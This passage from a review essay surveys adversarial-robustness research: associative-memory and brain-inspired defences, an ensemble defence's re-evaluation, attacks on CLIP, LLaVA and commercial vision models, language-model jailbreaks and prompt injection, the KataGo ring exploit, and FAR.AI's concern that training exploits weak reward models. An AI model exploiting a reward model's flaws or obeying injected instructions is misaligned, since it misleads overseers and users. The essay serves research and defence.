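Krotov and Hopfield tested this on MNIST with four values of the power $n$ in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017). The error on clean digits was 1.51% at $n=2$, 1.44% at $n=3$, 1.61% at $n=20$ and 1.80% at $n=30$. To attack a model, they followed the gradient from a test digit towards the model's second-ranked class and stopped one step past the decision boundary. At $n=2$, the result looked like the original digit with a little speckle. At $n=30$, it looked like a blend of two digits. The $n=30$ model correctly classified 97% of the images that fooled the $n=2$ and $n=3$ models.

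All four models were trained end to end on the same labels, so if the high-power model is really more robust, its robustness counts against premise 2. But this transfer test was mild, since the images had only just crossed the decision boundary of the model they were made for. Krotov and Hopfield did not measure accuracy under a white-box attack with a fixed budget. A high power also makes the gradient of every weak match almost zero, and an attacker may need those gradients to find a change that moves an image into another class.

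The effect may also depend on the model. Krotov and Hopfield found that ordinary deep networks with the same steep activation functions resisted attacks better than those with ReLUs, but less well than their own model. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that any network with such activations is robust.

### Why prototypes might resist attack

One theoretical result concerns the recovery of stored patterns. Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, considers an attacker who keeps flipping neurons while the network recovers a pattern. If the patterns are well separated and the network starts close enough to the right one, recovery succeeds as long as the fraction of neurons flipped per sweep through the network stays below

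$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{2(n-1)K}{N^{n-1}}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of patterns and $N$ the number of neurons. With few patterns, this is about 17% for $n=3$ but only 1.7% for $n=30$. The guarantee gets weaker as the power rises, so it cannot explain the MNIST result, although Gaikwad notes that the bound is conservative.

Thériault's PhD thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2024/2025), offers an explanation that does distinguish features from prototypes. In its model, one network generates many noisy examples from a hidden pattern, and a second network uses them to recover that pattern. An attacker replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of the hidden pattern's entries with entries from a single example and gives the result to the second network as its starting point.

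All the examples together pull the network towards the hidden pattern, while the chosen example pulls it towards itself. In the feature regime, where a single example reveals almost nothing about the hidden pattern, the network recovers the pattern if

$$\eta\alpha\,(1-\epsilon)^{n-1} > \epsilon^{n-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the amount of data relative to the size of the network, and $\eta$ depends on the noise in the examples. For $n=4$, the attacker has to replace half of the entries when $\eta\alpha = 1$ and two-thirds when $\eta\alpha = 8$. Random replacements have almost no effect in a large network. Simulations with 1,024 neurons agreed well with the formula for a typical example.

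In the prototype regime, each example closely resembles the hidden pattern, so the network still gives the right answer if an attacker pulls it to a stored example. Thériault argues that this is why Krotov and Hopfield's attacks on high-power models produced recognisable digits.

However, as Thériault acknowledges, the model has only one hidden pattern, so it contains no second class. A real attacker would push a 4 towards a stored prototype of a 9, and a model that settled on that prototype would misclassify the image. The size of the change the attacker needs then depends on the distance between prototypes of different classes. That distance may be large for handwritten digits, but two photographs of cats can differ more in their pixels than photographs of a cat and a dog in the same pose.

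### Brain-like front ends and neural data

Another approach keeps backpropagation but builds part of the visual system into the network. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) introduced VOneNet, which starts with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. The model's filters respond to stripes of various widths and directions, and their settings are based on measurements of monkey neurons. The model also adds noise similar to that of real neurons. The layers after it learn from ImageNet labels as usual.

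On a benchmark that combined white-box attacks with image corruptions, the reported gains were 18% over ordinary networks and 3% over the best earlier methods. Most of the gain over ordinary networks came from better resistance to attacks, and performance on corrupted images changed little. But the largest $\ell_\infty$ attack budget was 1/255, a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. The result shows that early filters and noise affect robustness, but not that they can replace adversarial training.

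*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tests front ends that imitate the retina and cortex by sampling an image from several fixation points. Their advantage over ordinary networks was largest under PGD and smallest under one-step FGSM. In that comparison, the perturbation limits ranged from about 1/255 to 5/255, and PGD took only five steps. An attack counted as successful only if the correct class dropped out of the network's top three predictions, which is a much easier standard for a defence than ordinary robust accuracy.

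Brain recordings can also serve as training targets. For *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Dapello, Kar and colleagues showed images to six macaques and recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. They then fine-tuned networks end to end to match these responses while still classifying objects. Networks that matched the recordings better also resisted adversarial attacks better and made errors more like those of people. The benefits carried over to other styles of image but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings, which suggests that the networks had not learned a generally better way to see.

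Human judgements are easier to collect than brain recordings. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained a model to imitate people's judgements of which images are most alike, then used it to fine-tune large vision models so that, for example, two animals would have more similar representations than an animal and a vehicle. This improved generalisation from few examples and accuracy under distribution shift. One of their tests, ImageNet-A, consists of "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that networks have difficulty classifying. The study is therefore good evidence for robustness to unusual images, but it leaves open whether the models resist small worst-case perturbations. Training on judgements about whole objects would put little pressure on a network to stop using a faint texture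 that reliably identifies an animal.

### A multi-scale ensemble and its re-evaluation

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) also takes inspiration from eye movements, and claims robustness without adversarial training. The paper points out that people's eyes move constantly, so the same object reaches the brain at different positions and levels of blur. Fort and Lakshminarayanan imitate this by giving their classifier four copies of each CIFAR image at once. The copies are reduced to widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels and enlarged again, with random noise, small shifts, and slight changes of contrast and colour.

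They also train a linear head on many of the network's layers, because an attack that makes the final layer predict "car" for a dog often leaves earlier layers predicting "dog". A procedure called CrossMax combines the heads by adjusting the scores so that no head or class can dominate, then taking a middling score for each class, such as the third highest. If an attacker gets one head out of ten to give "car" a score of 50 while the others give it 0, the average is 5 but the third highest is still 0.

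Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 figure was 5 points above the best earlier result. Attacks on the model also changed images in ways that people could interpret, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan took as a sign of robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model with the released code and attacked it in stages. Each of the PGD rows below adds something to the attack in the row above:

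| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + gradients from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

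CrossMax had masked the gradient, and the randomness hid it further. When Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, they could find perturbations more easily, and the perturbations they found also fooled the original model. They tested only 100 images, so each figure could be off by several points, but that is small compared with the fall from 62% to 11%. The fairest starting point is 62% because the 72% came from a larger model whose training code was not public.

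The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that its attack had exceeded the perturbation budget. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so perturbations could reach 160/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. In a preliminary test, Fort found that a stronger ensemble, built from 54 layers, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under adapted attacks. That is higher than 14% but less than half of the original 48%.

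Fort adds that some successful attacks at 8/255 also mislead people. A lecture audience, given a short list of classes, mostly took an attacked image of a house for a road and an attacked image of the sea for a mountain. These are two chosen examples, so they don't show how common this is. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that attacks within this budget sometimes change what a CIFAR-10 image shows.

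Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretable perturbations are not reliable evidence of robustness, since this model had them and still failed on most images. This also weakens the case for SoftHebb and dense associative memory, which rests partly on attacked digits that look like other digits.

The tests of those two methods were also milder than the one the ensemble failed. SoftHebb was tested with a white-box PGD attack that its creators had tuned, so its advantage on MNIST may be real, but an attack without gradients would help check whether competition between neurons hides more effective perturbations. For dense associative memory, an attacker could start with a low-power model, where gradients are informative, and raise the power in small steps while keeping the perturbation within a fixed budget. The results for VOneNet and for networks trained on monkey recordings most need testing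 with larger perturbation budgets, with gradients averaged over VOneNet's noise. Until someone runs such tests, adversarially trained networks remain far ahead in measured robust accuracy on photographs.

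## Systems not trained on class labels: vision-language models, language models and Go programs

Some of the most capable and widely used AI systems did not learn mainly from class labels, so they are another test of premise 2. Vision-language models learn about images from captions, language models learn by predicting text, and Go programs learn by playing against themselves. Researchers have found serious vulnerabilities in all three, though what counts as an attack differs between them.

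### Image encoders that learn from captions

CLIP learned from more than 400 million images paired with text from the web, using a contrastive loss. It classifies an image by picking the category caption with the most similar representation, so it doesn't need a head trained on labels. If CLIP fails, the cause therefore can't be a label-trained head that relies on brittle features, which is one possible explanation for the failures of self-supervised encoders.

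*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP on 14 image collections. Its average accuracy was 62.03% on clean images, 3.06% under ten steps of PGD at 1/255, and 0.05% under AutoAttack at the same budget. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy fell from 85.05% to 0.00% under AutoAttack, whereas the label-trained ResNet-50 of Gupta and colleagues kept 18.6% at that budget. The two networks differ in design and training data, so this doesn't show that training on captions produces less robust networks than training on labels, but premise 2 predicts that CLIP would be the more robust of the two.

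Adversarial fine-tuning raised CLIP's average accuracy under AutoAttack above 30%, whether it used captions or labels. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes a CLIP-style model trained on captions with adversarial attacks throughout. It roughly matched ordinary CLIP models on clean images, and on one collection of car photographs its robust accuracy was almost seven times that of the next-best model. Models trained on captions can therefore be robust, but only if their training also includes attacks.

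Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, tried to find which parts of CLIP make it vulnerable. They replaced parts of CLIP, starting at the input, with the same parts of an encoder fine-tuned by the Robust CLIP method. On one dataset under AutoAttack at 4/255, accuracy rose from 0% to 55.0% when they replaced only the first layer, which in the robust encoder smooths away fine detail. Replacing the next component as well raised it to 80.7%. These figures look high, because an encoder that Xing and colleagues trained with the same method kept only 43.65% on that dataset against perturbations a quarter as large. If the pattern holds, much of CLIP's brittleness comes from how its earliest layers handle edges and textures.

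### Models that answer questions about images

LLaVA connects a CLIP encoder to a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained versions of LLaVA with different encoders and averaged each version's accuracy over four sets of questions. The stronger attack in the table tries several correct answers as targets and attacks the most resistant images again at higher numerical precision.

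| Image encoder | Clean | 8/255, simpler attack | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.55% | 12.48% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet labels | 36.60% | 19.08% | 10.12% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with the Robust CLIP method | 48.54% | 25.92% | 14.19% |
| Adversarially trained on web captions | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| Same, with adversarial training of the language part | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

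Malik and colleagues also tried to protect LLaVA by keeping the ordinary CLIP encoder and adversarially training the parts after it. Clean accuracy fell to 36.5% and accuracy under the stronger attack stayed at zero, so training the later parts did not compensate for the encoder's brittle features.

Models lost less accuracy in milder tests. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports that a larger LLaVA model dropped from 87.4% to 79.0% at 8/255, and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision from 42.8% to 33.0%. But the paper's version of PGD took few steps, and Llama scored higher at 16/255 (36.2%) than at 8/255. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign, since a larger budget should help the attacker. Llama's clean score was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, probably because of how Fox and colleagues set up the model.

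The damage also depends on what the attack targets. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked PaliGemma, whose encoder also learned from captions, at 3/255. They tried only to change the encoder's output, not to change any particular answer. Accuracy fell from 95.94% to 70.97% on yes/no questions and from 72.69% to 32.44% on counting questions. Attacking the answers directly would probably do more damage. In the same study, PGD reduced the accuracy of a small DINOv2 encoder with a classification head from 94.89% to 0.00%, although the largest DINOv2 model had made the fewest errors on visibly altered images in the comparison of 36 vision models.

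Commercial systems are vulnerable even to attackers who cannot see their weights. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with subtly altered images meant to make them describe a different scene. In the best results, the attacks succeeded in 97% of cases, and in 93% when the attacker had never queried the target system beforehand. The reported image quality implies a typical change of at most about 8 steps out of 255 per colour value. Outsiders don't know exactly how the companies trained their image encoders, so they cannot trace the failures to one training objective.

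### Language models and size

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, and the text itself supplies the correct answer. Text comes in discrete pieces, so an attacker usually adds words that a reader could see, and rarely makes anything like a small change to every pixel. In a jailbreak, the added text gets the model to ignore its safety training. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

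*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how robustness changes with size in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Size alone did not reliably protect a model from attack. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a Pythia model more than 50 times as large as another was easier to attack. On a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

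Adversarial training helped much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unattacked text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image studies. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. They also kept most of their robustness against attacks slightly different from the one used in training, but no model was reliably robust to a very different attack.

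Howe and colleagues then compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. At every model size they studied, if the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate with less than twice the previous computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computation than defending it, but this is a long extrapolation from a few classification tasks.

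Newer work on language models also finds partial protection. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that training a model against an attacking model cut the success rates of four kinds of jailbreak from 45–62% to 7–25%. In *GPT-Red* (2026), resistance to prompt injections not used in training rose fairly steadily as an attacker and a defender trained against each other. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against it but worse against others, so a defender probably needs varied opponents to become generally robust.

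### Go programs that train by self-play

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It learns by playing against itself, so it needs no human labels. Go also seems a favourable case for robustness, because an opponent tries to exploit every weakness and the program plays far better than people.

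*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones, which KataGo's network evaluated as safe until the adversary captured it. The adversary also beat other superhuman programs, and human experts could copy its strategy.

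Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. KataGo's developer had added hand-made examples of the ring attack to its training games. Tseng and colleagues themselves ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against them. They also trained a new program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the network design was to blame. They then trained fresh adversaries against each program:

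| Program | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with hand-made examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with hand-made examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in nearly every game, and the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. But that adversary needed less than 5% of the computation spent on the program it beat. Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring, which people can defend against easily. The 91% result came from an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating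 positions. A third network design, the hybrid in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was more robust to the ring but still vulnerable, according to Tseng and colleagues.

Changing the network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely sees positions that a sensible player would avoid, so it can learn a rule for judging groups that works in ordinary games but fails on groups that form a ring. In that case the weakness is closer to a shortcut than to a non-robust feature. The adversary has no perturbation budget and can play any legal move, so it can steer the game into positions unlike those in training.

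### Labels are not necessary, but they may contribute

CLIP is the most useful of the three cases for premise 2, because attackers fooled it with the same small perturbations that fool label-trained classifiers. Training on class labels is therefore not necessary for this kind of vulnerability, though it may still add to it. If two networks both score near zero at a perturbation budget of 1/255, one may still need a perturbation twice as large as the other to be fooled, and only tests at smaller budgets would reveal the difference.

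None of these systems is a pure test of training without labels. Captions often name the object in the picture, so they contain some of the same information as class labels. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned their language-model classifiers on 20,000 labelled examples per task before attacking them, and chat models are trained further on human examples and ratings. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which is a binary target much like a two-class label, so KataGo's vulnerability could support the view that the problem comes from simple targets rather than from human labels as such.

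A comparison by Malik and colleagues gives some support to the case against labels. They tested a large caption-trained encoder before and after a further round of adversarial training on ImageNet labels. The extra round lowered LLaVA's score for captioning photographs under the stronger attack from 57.23 to 43.90. But it also lowered the score on clean photographs, from 122.66 to 106.33, so training on labels may simply have removed information that a good caption needs. The matched experiment by Gupta and colleagues is still a better test of the objective, and it found that the network trained without labels was more fragile.

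### Why exploitable helpers matter for alignment

The warning about exploitable helper models in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. One such helper is a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score a system's outputs. Training then adjusts the system to get high scores:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x)\right]$$

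Here $\pi_\theta$ is the system being trained, $x$ is one of its outputs and $r$ is the reward model's score. Training searches for outputs that raise this score, much as PGD searches for an image that raises a classifier's loss. If some useless outputs score highly because of a weak feature in the reward model, training will tend to find them, even if the system doesn't intend any deception.

Suppose one output in 100,000 triggers such a weakness. A person who checks 100 random outputs has a 0.1% chance of seeing one. Training that samples a million outputs will almost certainly produce several, and each high score makes similar outputs more likely. Average accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise against.

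FAR.AI's subjective ratings of several plans depend on how able the main system is to exploit its helper and on how much training rewards it for doing so:

| Plan | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI | Medium | High | High |
| Repeatedly imitating a team of copies of a model | High | Low | Medium |
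| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing a finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Auditing is safer because the audit gives no training signal, but some optimization pressure returns if developers keep changing a system until it passes. FAR.AI is less worried about weaknesses in the main system because a well-aligned system might be able to repair itself, whereas a faulty helper can misalign the main system from the start.

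In 2023, FAR.AI estimated that adversarial robustness had a 20% chance of being solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of being solved afterwards, and a 35% chance of never being solved. It defined "solved" to mean only that nobody could practically exploit systems to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI researchers also did the Go work and the study by Howe and colleagues, so those results do not independently support its concern.

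### Capability and layered safeguards

FAR.AI also considers the opposite view, that vulnerability results from incompetence and will fade as systems improve. Pre-training does make image classifiers more robust, and KataGo has known weaknesses, such as positions that require careful counting. The trend towards defence in larger language models also fits this view. KataGo is still the main evidence against it, because it plays at a superhuman level on average yet has a flaw that amateurs can understand. However, KataGo is a narrow system, and broader knowledge might have prevented the mistake.

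Another response is to assume that any model can be fooled and add further safeguards. If three checks each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But the Go adversary beat several programs, and images altered to fool other models also fooled commercial systems, so checks built from similar models could miss the same attacks.

Safeguards can also limit the damage without recognising the attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, found the strongest protection in systems that restrict which sources an AI agent may use for the details of its actions. For example, a system might let an agent take a payment address only from its user, not from a web page. Filters that look for malicious text do worse because the attacker can keep adapting to them.

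Such restrictions are harder to apply to a reward model, which must judge the outputs that might exploit it. People can correct its scores during training, but the main system may find new exploits faster than they can respond, or learn to mislead them too. FAR.AI therefore favours research on fault-tolerant alignment, methods that still work when the helper models are exploitable, though it says more work is needed to establish this approach.
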